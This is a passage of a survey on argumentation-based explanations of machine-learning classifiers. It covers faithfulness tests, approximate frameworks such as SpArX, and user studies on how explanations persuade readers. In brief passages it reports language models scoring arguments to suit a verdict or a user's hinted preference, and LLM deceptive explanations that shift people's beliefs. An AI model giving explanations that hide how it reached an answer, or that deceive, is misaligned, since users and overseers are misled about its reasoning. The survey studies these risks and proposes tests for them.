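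Checking an exact translation mostly involves running both models on several inputs and comparing the outputs. This would catch mistakes such as using the bias itself as the base score, evaluating the framework with a different semantics, or leaving out the weights. If every arrow in the example had a weight of 1 or −1, the support and the attack would cancel when both features are 1. The strength would then be .269 instead of .622, which reverses the prediction. A drawing that shows only the signs of the arrows would look the same with either set of weights.

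Some classifiers have no exact translation of this kind. A logistic unit with finite weights never returns exactly 0 or 1, so it cannot replace the second step of the toy chain, which returns both.

### Networks with hidden layers

A *multilayer perceptron* is a neural network whose neurons form layers, each feeding the next. The layers between the inputs and the outputs are called *hidden*. Potyka translates every neuron as above. Because the arrows only run forwards, one pass from the inputs to the outputs computes all the strengths, using the same calculation as the network. Every arrow is a connection in the network, so the framework also passes the structural test.

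Potyka then checks this semantics against fourteen properties that argumentation theorists want from a measure of strength. One is a reinforcement property like the one from which Rago, Baroni and Toni derived their rule for drawing arrows. Another is that an attacker and a supporter of equal strength cancel out. The semantics satisfies all fourteen, with one exception for arguments whose base score is exactly 0 or 1, because their strength can never change. This result surprised him because nobody had designed neural networks with argumentation in mind.

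These properties mostly concern an argument and its direct attackers and supporters, so they don't establish how a feature affects the output through several layers. A network for XOR illustrates this. It has two hidden neurons, one for "at least one of A and B" and one for "both A and B". The first has a bias of −5 and the second a bias of −15, and A and B support both with a weight of 10. The output has a bias of −5. The "at least one" neuron supports it with a weight of 10, and the "both" neuron attacks it with a weight of −10.

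| A | B | "At least one" | "Both" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | .007 | .000 | .007 |
| 1 | 0 | .993 | .007 | .992 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.000 | .993 | .007 |

If A is 1 and B is 0, changing A to 0 lowers the output from .992 to .007. If both are 1, the same change raises it from .007 to .992. The arrows and weights are identical in the two cases, so their signs don't show whether A raises or lowers the output overall. A graph with one argument per feature has no arrows for XOR if each arrow has to hold for all inputs. The hidden neurons supply the joint arguments that such a graph lacks, but they aren't labeled with meanings like "both A and B", so someone has to work out what each neuron responds to.

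The larger problem is the framework's size. A network with 20 features, two hidden layers of 50 neurons and one output becomes a framework with 121 arguments and 3,550 arrows. Potyka concedes that such networks remain difficult to understand because of their size and density. He sees more promise in building a small framework first, converting it into a sparse network and training the weights on data. The result would be a classifier that people can read from the start, as Rudin recommends.

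### Two exact frameworks for one text classifier

Even a small exact framework can leave open which reason matters most. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2022), in *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers*, study logistic regression models whose features are patterns in a text. Their example is the sentence "There is nothing better than hot sausages of this restaurant", which matches four patterns in a classifier of positive and negative reviews:

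| Pattern | Matching words | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| "nothing" followed closely by a positive word | nothing better | −.9 |
| "nothing" | nothing | −.4 |
| a positive word | better | 1.2 |
| "hot" and "sausages" | hot sausages | .5 |

With a bias of −.1, the sum is .3, so the probability of a positive review is .574. "Better" comes first in a list of weights. This model has learned to discount a positive word that follows "nothing", but the list shows the discount as a separate reason.

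Their method, AXPLR, connects related patterns. One pattern is *more specific* than another if every text that matches the first also matches the second, but not the other way round. Each pattern becomes an argument with the absolute value of its weight as its base score, and the sign of the weight determines which class it favours. Two connected arguments support each other's case if they favour the same class, in which case the arrow is a support, and otherwise it is an attack. A *default argument* represents the bias. The strength of an argument is

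base score + Σ (strength of each supporter / its number of outgoing arrows) − Σ (strength of each attacker / its number of outgoing arrows).

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni were unsure which way the arrows should point, so they defined two versions. In the *bottom-up* version, general patterns act on specific ones, and the most specific patterns act on the default argument. "Nothing better" then has a strength of .9 + .4 − 1.2 = .1 in favour of a negative review. In the *top-down* version, specific patterns act on general ones. "Nothing better" splits its .9 equally between its two arrows, so "nothing" gets a strength of .4 + .45 = .85 and "better" gets 1.2 − .45 = .75.

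The default argument, which favours a negative review, ends up with a strength of −.3 in both versions:

- bottom-up: .1 + .1 − .5 = −.3
- top-down: .1 + .85 − .75 − .5 = −.3

A negative strength means the prediction is the opposite class, here with probability φ(.3) = .574. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni prove that both versions always reproduce the model's probability.

Yet they give different main reasons for the positive review. In the bottom-up version, the only one is "hot sausages", with .5. In the top-down version it is "better", with .75. Comparing outputs can't settle which is right, but changing the sentence can. Suppose someone replaces some of the words with neutral ones that match no pattern:

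| Words replaced | Sum afterwards | P(positive) afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| none | .3 | .574 |
| hot sausages | −.2 | .450 |
| better | 0 | .500 |
| nothing | 1.6 | .832 |
| nothing better | .4 | .599 |

Replacing "hot sausages" reverses the prediction, while replacing "better" only brings it to a tie, so "hot sausages" matters more. The bottom-up version ranks them correctly, and its strength of .1 for "nothing better" is exactly the effect of replacing the whole phrase. The top-down version splits the weight of the pattern that needs both words equally between them, so its strengths equal the words' Shapley values.

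Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni think both versions are legitimate in different situations. They consider the plain list of weights already faithful and want AXPLR to be more *plausible*. In this example, the bottom-up version also describes the words' effect more accurately, which they don't claim as a separate benefit.

A further step makes the framework easier to read by reversing the class of every argument with a negative strength and relabeling the arrows to match. After this step, "nothing" no longer supports an argument whose final verdict is positive, and the number of properties the framework satisfies rises from three to nine, out of the eleven that the paper checks. The two that still fail require a stronger set of attackers to weaken the target more, and a stronger set of supporters to strengthen it more. They fail because an argument shares its strength among its outgoing arrows.

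The last step, choosing what to show, can reduce this accuracy. In a model for detecting spam, the default argument has a base score of 5.8 in favour of "not spam", so a message that matches no pattern has a 0.3% probability of being spam. The model therefore classifies most ordinary messages as "not spam" mainly because little counts against that answer. But the short form of an AXPLR explanation lists only the strongest patterns that support or attack the default argument, and leaves out its base score. The full framework would include the base score, but for messages correctly flagged as spam it has an average of 36 arguments and either 49 or 61 arrows, depending on the version.

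### Frameworks that approximate a network

A smaller framework is easier to read, but it can no longer match the network exactly. *SpArX* (2023), by Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni, introduces a method that groups hidden neurons with similar outputs, replaces each group with a single neuron, and translates the smaller network into a framework.

Suppose two hidden neurons have strengths of .6 and .8, and their arrows to the output have weights of 3 and −1. With an output bias of 0, the output is φ(1.8 − .8) = φ(1), or .731. Merging the neurons averages their incoming weights and biases, which gives a single neuron with a strength of about .71, and adds their outgoing weights, which gives its arrow a weight of 2. The output is now φ(1.42), or .805. The attack has also disappeared, so the smaller graph doesn't show that one of the original neurons lowered the output.

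The merged weight can be chosen to fit one explained input. With a weight of 1.41, the output is .731 again, as in the network. For another input, the two neurons may have strengths of .8 and .6, which gives a network output of .858. The merged neuron still has a strength of .71, so the fitted framework still returns .731, while the general one returns .805, which is closer to the network's output. An evaluator should therefore also test a framework fitted to one input on nearby inputs, because the fitting guarantees that it agrees with the network at the explained input.

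SpArX separates two kinds of error. *Input-output unfaithfulness* measures how far the outputs of the small network differ from those of the original. *Structural unfaithfulness* measures how far the merged neurons differ from the neurons they replace. The two can come apart, as an illustration by Peacock, Mansi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*, happens to show. It gives the strengths in a network that classifies iris flowers, before and after SpArX has merged each hidden layer into one neuron:

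| Layer | Original network | Small framework |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | .83, .00 | .0142 |
| Second hidden layer | .02, .00, 1.00 | .0001 |
| Outputs for the three species | .00, .99, 1.00 | .0000, 1.0000, 1.0000 |

The small framework closely matches the original's outputs but not its hidden neurons. The squared differences add up to about .0001 for the outputs, and to about 1.67 for the hidden neurons and their replacements. In the original, the third neuron of the second hidden layer is fully active, and its arrow to the species *virginica* has a weight of 11.91. In the small framework, the only arrows to the outputs come from a neuron with almost no strength. Unless those arrows have very large weights, the outputs come almost entirely from their base scores and the measurements of the flower hardly affect them, which a comparison of the outputs alone would not reveal.

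The example is extreme, with a single neuron left in each hidden layer. *ILLC* (2025) compresses the network iteratively, layer by layer, to improve SpArX's structural faithfulness. This order makes sense because an error in an early layer changes the input to every later layer.

### Do the reasons survive the merging?

Peacock and colleagues tested whether explanations of the small framework agree with explanations of the full one. They trained networks with one or two hidden layers of 10 to 100 neurons on four datasets. For every argument, they computed how strongly the output responds to a small change in the argument's base score, both before and after merging, then compared the result for each merged neuron with the average for the neurons it replaced.

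| Data | Rank correlation, 50% sparsification | Rank correlation, 90% | Top ten preserved, 50% | Top ten preserved, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | .867 | .859 | 64% | 75% |
| Diabetes | .984 | .816 | 71% | 49% |
| Cancer | .942 | .824 | 68% | 47% |
| COMPAS | .991 | .926 | 73% | 53% |

They conclude that sparsification generally preserves these scores well. That is fair for the overall ranking, but readers usually see only the top of the list, and at 90% sparsification about half of the top ten arguments change on three of the four datasets.

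The iris result is less impressive than it looks. A network with four features and one hidden layer of 100 neurons would have about 14 arguments left after 90% sparsification. Two random selections of ten from those 14 would share 71% of their arguments on average. With a smaller network, ten or fewer arguments would remain, and the agreement would be perfect by default. This probably explains why the iris figure rises as more neurons are removed.

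Comparing averages also hides disagreement within a group. In one of the paper's examples, two neurons with scores of 1 and −2 form a group with an average of −0.5. If the merged neuron also scores −0.5, the explanation passes the test as preserved, even though it no longer includes the reason in favour.

A more basic difficulty is that, according to a note in the paper, these scores come from frameworks without weights on the arrows. Leaving out the weights changed the output of the two-feature unit from .622 to .269. High agreement between two unweighted frameworks therefore doesn't show that either one describes the network.

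Peacock and colleagues conclude that scores for individual *arrows* are not preserved as well. They calculated these scores with an approximation of Shapley values, which is so slow that they used hidden layers of only 2 to 10 neurons. The correlations started at around .8 and fell as sparsification increased. This result matters for anyone who wants a relational explanation, since such an explanation is about the arrows.

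The same care is needed when a framework learns to imitate a classifier. In *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers*, training only encourages agreement with the classifier on the features that go into the exchange of arguments. The paper therefore separately measures, on a test set, whether the arguments the two agents exchange lead to the classifier's answer. Measuring only the first kind of agreement would test material that the reader never sees.

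The most direct check of any approximation is to test the reasons shown to the reader against the original classifier, changing one feature at a time. This check doesn't depend on how the framework was built.

### Frameworks that make the decision

Some systems use argumentation to reach the answer. Rago, Čyras and colleagues describe a 2015 method by Lucas Carstens and Francesca Toni for classifying a sentence as positive or negative. Its framework contains arguments for the possible classes and others based on characteristics of the sentence. The base scores can come from an ordinary classifier, for instance from its confidence, and the method chooses the class with the strongest argument. Carstens and Toni reported better accuracy on tweets and film reviews.

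*Argumentative large language models*, which Gabriel Freedman and colleagues presented in 2025, verify claims using a similar division of work. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim and scores them. A fixed semantics then computes the claim's strength, which determines the verdict.

One widely used semantics, DF-QuAD, shows how the second step can work. It combines the strengths of all supporters into S = 1 − Π(1 − sᵢ), and those of all attackers into A in the same way. If the claim has base score β, its strength is β + (1 − β)(S − A) when S is at least A, and β − β(A − S) otherwise. Suppose that β is .5 and that the system accepts any claim with a strength above .5:

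| Scores of supporters | Scores of attackers | Strength of the claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| .8 | .6 | .60 | true |
| .8 | .9 | .45 | false |
| .8, .8 | .9 | .53 | true |

A graph of the second row accurately explains why the system rejected the claim. If the attacker had scored 0.6, the verdict would have been different, and anyone can check this by hand. The graph doesn't explain why the language model gave the attacker a score of 0.9.

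The third row shows an error that can arise before the calculation begins. The second supporter might only restate the first. The semantics cannot detect this, so it counts both, which reverses the verdict. Readers of a support graph risk the same double counting when branches share evidence, but here the system makes the error.

The explanation is exact for the final calculation but doesn't show where the arguments and scores came from. The language model may have scored the arguments to fit a verdict it was already likely to give, or because of some cue in the wording of the claim. An evaluator can test for this by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as adding a mention of which verdict the user hopes for, and checking whether the scores change. If they do, the hint influenced the verdict even though no argument in the graph mentions it. Running the model several times on the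 same claim would show how much the graph varies by chance.

If the argumentative system's verdicts were right more often than those the language model gives when asked directly, that would be a good reason to use the system, but it wouldn't show that the arguments match the model's internal reasoning. The graph would still accurately explain the system's verdicts if they were right less often.

A framework that makes the decision itself has one advantage over an approximation, which is that users can affect the decision by editing the framework. A user who thinks the attacker in the third row is false can remove it, which raises the strength of the claim from .53 to .98. Deleting an arrow from a SpArX graph changes the explanation but not the network.

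### Explaining the framework itself

A framework with dozens of arguments needs an explanation of its own, and that explanation can be inaccurate even if the framework is exact. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, discuss three ways to score the influence of one argument on another:

- The *removal-based* score is the change in the target's strength when the argument is removed.
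- The *gradient-based* score is the target's response to a tiny change in the argument's base score.
- The *Shapley-based* score averages the effect of adding the argument to every possible selection of the others.

The first two can have opposite signs. Suppose an argument A stands for the dose of a drug, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its current strength is .7. It supports two intermediate arguments, "enough to work" with a bias of −5 and "too much" with a bias of −15, both with a weight of 20. The first supports recovery with a weight of 10 and the second attacks it with a weight of −10. With a bias of −5 for recovery, Potyka's semantics gives these strengths:

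| Strength of A | Recovery |
|---|---|
| 0 (removed) | .007 |
| .70 | .910 |
| .75 | .500 |

Removing A lowers recovery by about .90, so the removal-based score is positive. Raising A slightly also lowers recovery, so the gradient-based score is negative. Both scores are correct, but they measure different effects. The removal-based score is the one to give a patient who asks whether the drug helped, while a doctor considering a higher dose needs the gradient-based score.

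Yin and colleagues are mainly interested in why one argument is stronger than another. They give the example of a striped, herbivorous animal that a framework classifies as a zebra. All base scores are .5 and the semantics is DF-QuAD. Stripes and being a herbivore both support "zebra", which gets a strength of .875. Being a herbivore also supports "horse", but stripes attack it, so "horse" stays at .5. To explain the gap of .375, they subtract an argument's score for "horse" from its score for "zebra":

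| Scoring method | Stripes | Herbivore |
|---|---|---|
| removal | .375 | −.125 |
| gradient | .750 | −.250 |
| Shapley | .4375 | −.0625 |

All three methods pick out stripes as the reason for "zebra rather than horse". Being a herbivore has negative scores, even though it supports "zebra", because it supports "horse" more and so narrows the gap between the two. Removing it would lower "zebra" by only .125, since stripes already support that class, but would lower "horse" by .25.

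Yin and colleagues define a property called *counterfactuality*, which closely resembles the dialectical test. Removing an argument with a positive score must reduce the gap, and removing one with a negative score must increase it. The removal-based score always has this property because it measures that change. The other two can violate it, as the gradient does in the drug example.

Subtraction also saves work when there are many alternatives. The score for "zebra rather than tiger" equals the score for "zebra rather than horse" plus the score for "horse rather than tiger". With 30 possible diagnoses there are 435 pairs, but for each argument an analyst needs to compute the scores for only 29 of them and can get the rest by addition.

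Sometimes the question is why the answer changed after an update. Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón (2025), in *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*, use a small framework about whether to buy or sell a commodity. The argument a supports buying (b) and attacks selling (c). The base scores are 1 for a and b and 5 for c, and each argument's strength is its base score plus the strengths of its supporters minus those of its attackers. An update then makes three changes. It raises the base score of a to 2, adds an argument e that attacks c with a base score of 3, and adds an argument d with a base score of 1 that attacks a and supports e. Here are the results for every combination of these changes:

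| Changes made | Strength of b (buy) | Strength of c (sell) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 4 |
| a | 3 | 3 |
| d | 1 | 5 |
| e | 2 | 1 |
| a and d | 2 | 4 |
| a and e | 3 | 0 |
| d and e | 1 | 1 |
| a, d and e | 2 | 0 |

Before the update selling was stronger, and afterwards buying is. Kampik and colleagues count a tie as a change in the order too. They distinguish three kinds of explanation:

- A *sufficient* explanation is a set of changes that is enough to alter the order without the others. The change to a is enough, and so is the addition of e.
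- A *counterfactual* explanation must also restore the old order if someone reverses it and keeps the other changes. Only e does this by itself, because without it selling is ahead by 4 to 2. Reversing the change to a leaves a tie.
- A *necessary* explanation is a set from which at least one change has to occur. Here it consists of a and e.

Adding d makes buying weaker relative to selling in every combination, so d worked against the change. Someone who explained the change by listing everything new would wrongly cite d as well.

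## Testing what readers infer from the explanation

The tests in the earlier sections compare an explanation with a model, each using a definition of "supports" fixed in advance. A reader who sees only an arrow has to guess what it means, so an arrow that is true in the sense its designer intended can be false in the sense the reader infers.

The naive Bayes feature with three values shows how far these senses can differ. The class has probability .8 if the value is A, .6 if it is B, .2 if it is C, and .5 if it is unknown. Suppose the values are ordered C, B, A, the current value is B, and an explanation presents B as supporting the class.

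| What a reader may take "B supports the class" to mean | Where this meaning is used | True here? | What the reader expects if B becomes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any other value would make the class less probable | dialectical test | no | the probability falls |
| B makes the class more probable than the other values do on average | stochastic kit | yes | nothing definite |
| A higher value makes the class more probable | Altruist | yes | the probability rises |
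| Learning that the value is B makes the class more probable | weight of evidence | yes | nothing definite |
| Any other value would change the classifier's answer | critical influences | no | the answer changes |

In fact, the probability rises to .8 and the answer stays the same. Which rule for drawing arrows is accurate therefore depends partly on how readers interpret the arrow. To find out, a researcher should ask readers about changing B to A. Asking about C would reveal little, because the probability falls to .2, which is compatible with every reading in the table.

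Rago and colleagues recommend different kits for different readers: monotonic arrows for those who want sharp explanations and accept that they may get none, stochastic arrows for those who prefer a fuller graph, and critical influences for those who want to reverse a prediction. These recommendations are reasonable, but Rago and colleagues tested none of them on people in the 2020 paper.

### The DARX user study

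Albini and colleagues ran an experiment to see whether the dialectical test agrees with human judgement. They recruited 72 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, but only 40 (56%) passed the attention checks. These consisted of questions about trivial information visible on the screen and timers to catch people who skipped through the questions.

The questions were about the naive Bayes classifier for the Shuttle data, which recommends a control mode from six features: wind direction, wind strength, positioning, the sign and magnitude of the altimeter error, and sky condition. Albini and colleagues chose this dataset because lay people can easily understand the problem and because some features have more than two values.

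Each participant answered six questions. Each question showed a DARX with the feature values and the predicted probability p, which was .979 for "automatic" in the published example. Green arrows with a plus sign marked positive reasons, and red arrows with a minus sign marked negative ones. The participant was asked what would happen to p if one more reason were added, such as a positive reason from the magnitude of the altimeter error. The options were "increases", "decreases", "remains unchanged" and "I don't know".

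For both positive and negative reasons, most answers matched the researchers' hypothesis that adding a positive reason raises p and adding a negative one lowers it. All results differed significantly from random answers (p-values far below .001), which the researchers modelled as a 50% chance of the expected answer. That standard is fairly demanding, since someone picking blindly among the four options would give the expected answer only a quarter of the time.

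But a p-value can be tiny even when many answers go against the hypothesis. Forty people answering six questions each give 240 answers. If the test treated those as independent, the p-value would be about three in a million with only 65% of answers supporting the hypothesis.

Albini and colleagues also report that participants who answered more consistently were more likely to agree with the hypothesis. They scored consistency as the number of answers that followed the same pattern, whether expected or not, so a score of 6 means that all six answers fitted the hypothesis or that none did. This second result adds less than it seems to. Suppose that every participant is equally good and gives the expected answer 70% of the time:

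| Consistency | Share of these participants whose pattern is the expected one |
|---|---|
| 3 | evenly split |
| 4 | 84% |
| 5 | 97% |
| 6 | 99% |

In this example, agreement rises with consistency because most answers fit the hypothesis, even though no participant understands the graphs better than any other.

The experiment supports the claim that attentive people read the signs as directions of change. About one in six of the reasons from LIME and SHAP for this same classifier fail the dialectical test. If readers also treat the LIME and SHAP signs as directions, they will get the direction of some changes wrong.

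### Adding a reason and changing a value

The dialectical test replaces a feature's value, whereas the question in the experiment was about adding a reason, which a participant could understand in several ways.

The explanation might simply list one more reason for the same prediction. In that case p stays at .979, and "remains unchanged" is the right answer, although the study counts it as unexpected.

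The classifier might instead receive the value of a previously unknown feature. In the three-valued example, receiving the value B raises the probability from .5 to .6. Someone who thinks of reasons in this way will answer as the researchers expected, but will also call B a positive reason, even though it isn't one in a DARX.

A feature might also change from a value with no arrow to a value with one, as when B becomes A. If the classifier's answer stays the same, the expected response is then always correct, because a support arrow requires the new value to make the answer more probable than any other value would, including the old one.

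So the expected answers are compatible with both the dialectical test and looser meanings of "reason". The Shuttle data would have allowed a question that distinguishes them. In the experiments of Rago and colleagues, the stochastic kit turned all the influences in the Shuttle classifier into arrows, while the monotonic kit left out 16.4% of them. A researcher could show people one of those 16.4%, replace the value with one that breaks the pattern, and ask what happens to p. Wrong answers from most people would be evidence that readers need the strict test. If people instead said that it depends on the new value, the looser arrow would not have misled them.

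The study also had no comparison group that saw LIME or SHAP explanations. Participants would presumably have given the same answers about a SHAP graph in the same colours, since readers can't tell from its appearance which arrows are false. The researchers scored the answers against their hypothesis rather than against the classifier, so we can't tell from the results whether anyone understood the classifier better. They left structural accuracy for later work because testing it would require participants who can understand how the model is built.

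### Designing a test that separates accuracy from persuasion

Albini and colleagues stress that trust, an attitude of the user, and trustworthiness, a property of the system, can each exist without the other. An experiment that measures only trust therefore can't show whether an explanation is good. Confalonieri and Alonso-Moral add that researchers planning a rigorous user study have to decide on its goals, questions, participants and evaluation method. To distinguish descriptive from persuasive explanations in Herman's sense, researchers should keep the model fixed, vary only the accuracy of the explanation, and separately measure how well people predict the model's behaviour and how much they trust or like it.

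The toy chain can serve as an example. One group sees the DARX for the all-plus input. Another sees the same drawing with a false support arrow from d (currency devaluation) to c (a drop in consumer confidence), which is the arrow that the SHAP variant adds. Both groups then predict what the classifier will do after a change:

| Change | Question | Correct answer | Accurate graph suggests | Graph with the false arrow suggests |
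|---|---|---|---|---|
| n becomes − | P(c = +)? | falls | falls | falls |
| h becomes − | P(c = +)? | rises | rises | rises |
| d becomes − | P(c = +)? | no change | no change | falls |
| h becomes − | P(e = +)? | no change | rises | rises |

The two groups differ only in the third row, so averaging over many easy questions could hide the errors that the false arrow causes. The last row tests for a different failure, in which readers follow the path from h through c to e and draw a false conclusion even though the arrows are true.

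The experiment also needs a group that sees the prediction without any explanation. Most people would correctly guess, without a graph, that bad news makes a drop in consumer confidence more likely and a healthy housing market makes it less likely. Many would also guess that devaluation matters, so here the false arrow fits common sense, unlike the accurate graph. If a researcher used only models that behave as people expect, a plausible explanation would look accurate whether or not it was.

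After these questions, participants rate how much they trust the classifier and how much they like the explanation. If both groups give similar ratings but the group with the false arrow predicts worse, readers can't tell the two graphs apart. The explanation did harm if that group predicts worse than people who saw no explanation.

The researcher could also ask about a different input. When h and n are both −, d does support c, so a reader who takes the first graph as a description of the whole classifier will answer incorrectly. Such mistakes would show that people apply a local explanation to inputs it doesn't cover, and the researcher should score them separately from mistakes about the input the graph explains.

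Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment used part of this design. It kept the classifier the same but measured the experts' trust, not whether they could predict what the classifier would do.

### Data scientists and scrambled explanations

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) came closer, with a study of people who build models for a living. It examined the SHAP Python package, which the researchers used to explain a set of boosted decision trees, and an implementation of *generalized additive models* (GAMs). GAMs add up a separate contribution from each feature, so people can read the model itself off a set of charts.

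They first watched eleven data scientists work with census data in which they had planted common faults. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the people who earned over $50,000 with 38, the average age in the data, so the model learned to associate being 38 with a high income. Only four of the eleven noticed that something was wrong with the ages. One participant saw the spike at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six planted issues but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

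In the case of the ages, the chart accurately described a faulty model. Participants had what they needed to find the fault, but most missed it, and some used the tools to explain away what looked suspicious.

In a survey of 197 data scientists, the researchers then varied the accuracy of the explanations. About half saw the tool's real output. The others saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important and vice versa. The underlying models were the same for both groups.

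| What the survey measured | Real compared with scrambled explanations |
|---|---|
| Correct answers about what the charts show | no difference |
| Confidence in understanding the charts | no difference |
| Confidence that the explanations were reasonable | no difference |
| Confidence that the model was reasonable | lower with scrambled explanations |
| Suspicions about the data, model or tool | no difference |
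| Rating of the model as ready for deployment | no difference |

When Kaur and colleagues' participants saw false explanations that made no sense, they had less confidence in the model, even though it hadn't changed. Their opinion of the explanations stayed the same. Kaur and colleagues find the drop in confidence reassuring, but in a real project, the same reaction could lead a team to discard a good model because of a faulty explanation tool.

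Even that loss of confidence had little effect on decisions. About two thirds of participants rated the model as ready for deployment, often on intuition or because the charts looked thorough. One participant with scrambled SHAP charts said that explaining a high income by a college education, a full-time job, a civilian spouse and white race "makes actual sense". More experienced data scientists were less prone to this.

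The survey measured how well people read the charts, not how well they could predict the model. One question asked for the third most important feature "according to the explanation system", which a person could answer correctly from a chart that misrepresented the model. GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users and found the task less demanding. They were also more sceptical of the model when the charts were scrambled, which suggests that a readable format helps people notice that something is wrong. The comparison is imperfect because each tool explained a different model.

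### Persuasive wording with the prediction held fixed

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied how persuasive the explanations were instead of how accurate they were. Their 320 participants judged whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw the facts of the case and a prediction from GPT-4o, a language model by OpenAI. Some also saw an explanation by the same model in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

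The researchers kept only cases where the model made the same prediction in all three styles, so differences between the groups can't come from different predictions. They also checked that the texts were similar in length and reading level. But the extreme versions contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so they differed in more than persuasiveness.

The explanations did not significantly change how often participants were right. But participants who read neutral explanations followed the model significantly more often than those who saw only the prediction. With the extreme style, this effect seemed to taper off and participants took much longer to decide.

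More reliance with no gain in accuracy is possible because people can follow wrong predictions as well as right ones. Suppose the model is right in 14 of 20 cases:

| | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions followed | Cases in which the person follows the model | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without an explanation | 12 of 14 | 3 of 6 | 15 | 15 |
| With an explanation | 13 of 14 | 4 of 6 | 17 | 15 |

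These numbers are invented, but Marusich and colleagues found a similar pattern when they looked at right and wrong predictions separately. Much of the extra reliance came from cases in which the model was wrong. That analysis was exploratory, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily. The study's explanations date from March 2025, but newer models wrote similar ones from the same prompts, and the researchers don't expect these would have changed the results much.

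The experiment tested decisions about the world rather than predictions about the model, and the researchers didn't check whether GPT-4o's explanations described how it had reached its answers. A neutral style doesn't guarantee accuracy, yet the neutral explanations raised reliance the most.

Marusich and colleagues also summarise a 2025 study by David Martens and others, which used language models to turn SHAP output into stories. General readers found the stories more convincing than the SHAP output in 93% of cases. Their understanding of the model's reasoning tended to improve greatly, but they did not agree with its decisions more often. However, the stories will also repeat any false reasons in the SHAP output and make them more convincing.

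### What argument form does to readers

The case for presenting explanations as arguments starts from how people already reason. Scheffers, Bex and Brinkhuis (2026), in *Empirically Testing Explanation Preferences in Computational Argumentation*, point out that people look for arguments to support their conclusions, evaluate the arguments of others, and often explain why one thing happened rather than another. An argument graph suits these habits because it splits an explanation into separate claims that a reader can challenge one at a time, and it shows the reasons for and against an answer side by side.

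Their experiment tested which arguments people choose when they explain something. In one scenario, a witness says she saw Stephen at the crime scene, which is the argument for his guilt. Stephen's father testifies that the family was having dinner at the time, and Stephen says that he has never been to the scene. Participants could defend the original argument with any of these replies:

- The father is forgetful, which answers the father.
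- A picture shows Stephen at the scene two years ago, which answers Stephen.
- Neither man is a reliable witness, which answers both.
- Someone used the witness's credit card near the scene, which answers neither.

The researchers compared people's choices with formal definitions. An explanation is *sufficient* if it answers every counterargument and includes nothing irrelevant. It is *compact* if it is sufficient and removing any one of its arguments would make it insufficient. It is *minimal* if no sufficient explanation has fewer arguments. Five of the 15 possible selections in this scenario are sufficient, and two of those are compact. The first contains only the unreliability of both men, and the second combines the forgetful father with the picture. Only the first is minimal.

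Scheffers and colleagues conclude that the definitions largely agree with the explanations people give. They also describe an earlier experiment in which people preferred arguments that defend a conclusion directly to arguments that defend its defenders. Readers of a DARX may therefore pay less attention to the reasons behind an intermediate variable such as c, even though showing such variables is a main advantage of the format.

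These findings concern what people consider a good explanation. The participants had to assume the original argument was true and defend it, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would have noticed a false one. Herman's worry about scoring explanations by asking people also applies if designers choose explanations only for their fit with such preferences.

Arguments in the courtroom scenario also work differently from the arrows in a DARX. The witness's claim stands only if somebody answers every counterargument, whereas an attack in a DARX only lowers a probability. A reader who expects an answer to every attack could conclude that the prediction is unjustified. Albini and colleagues asked which way a reason moves the probability, and a natural next question would be whether readers draw this conclusion.

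Presenting a false account as an argument can also make it more persuasive. Marusich and colleagues review research suggesting that messages from language models persuade people more when they emphasise logical reasoning than when they appeal to emotion. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Valdemar Danry and others, in which deceptive explanations by language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

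Some designers want explanations to persuade. Stumpf (2019) argues that explanations for some systems should aim at "persuasive engagement" to affect trust and user satisfaction. In a dissertation on argumentative explanations in recommender systems, Hernandez Bocanegra found that answering users' questions can improve their opinion of the explanations and of the system's transparency, and raise their trust. Users may well be right to prefer a system that answers questions, but a system that invented its answers might get the same ratings.

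The evidence that readers will accept false reasons is stronger than the evidence that they will catch them. Much of the latter evidence comes from how people treat one another's arguments in general. Kaur and colleagues tested the question more directly by showing false explanations to professionals, and few objected. However, none of these studies compared a true argument graph with a false one, so they don't show whether argument graphs do better or worse than charts.

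Readers could scrutinise a graph more usefully if they could test each arrow themselves, by changing a feature and watching the probability. A reader who doubts that devaluation counts towards c would change d to − and see the probability stay at .60. This test takes one prediction, and its result doesn't depend on how convincing the arrow looks. But such tests also let people learn what changes the classifier's output, and Albini and colleagues warn that users who know its inner workings may be able to manipulate it.
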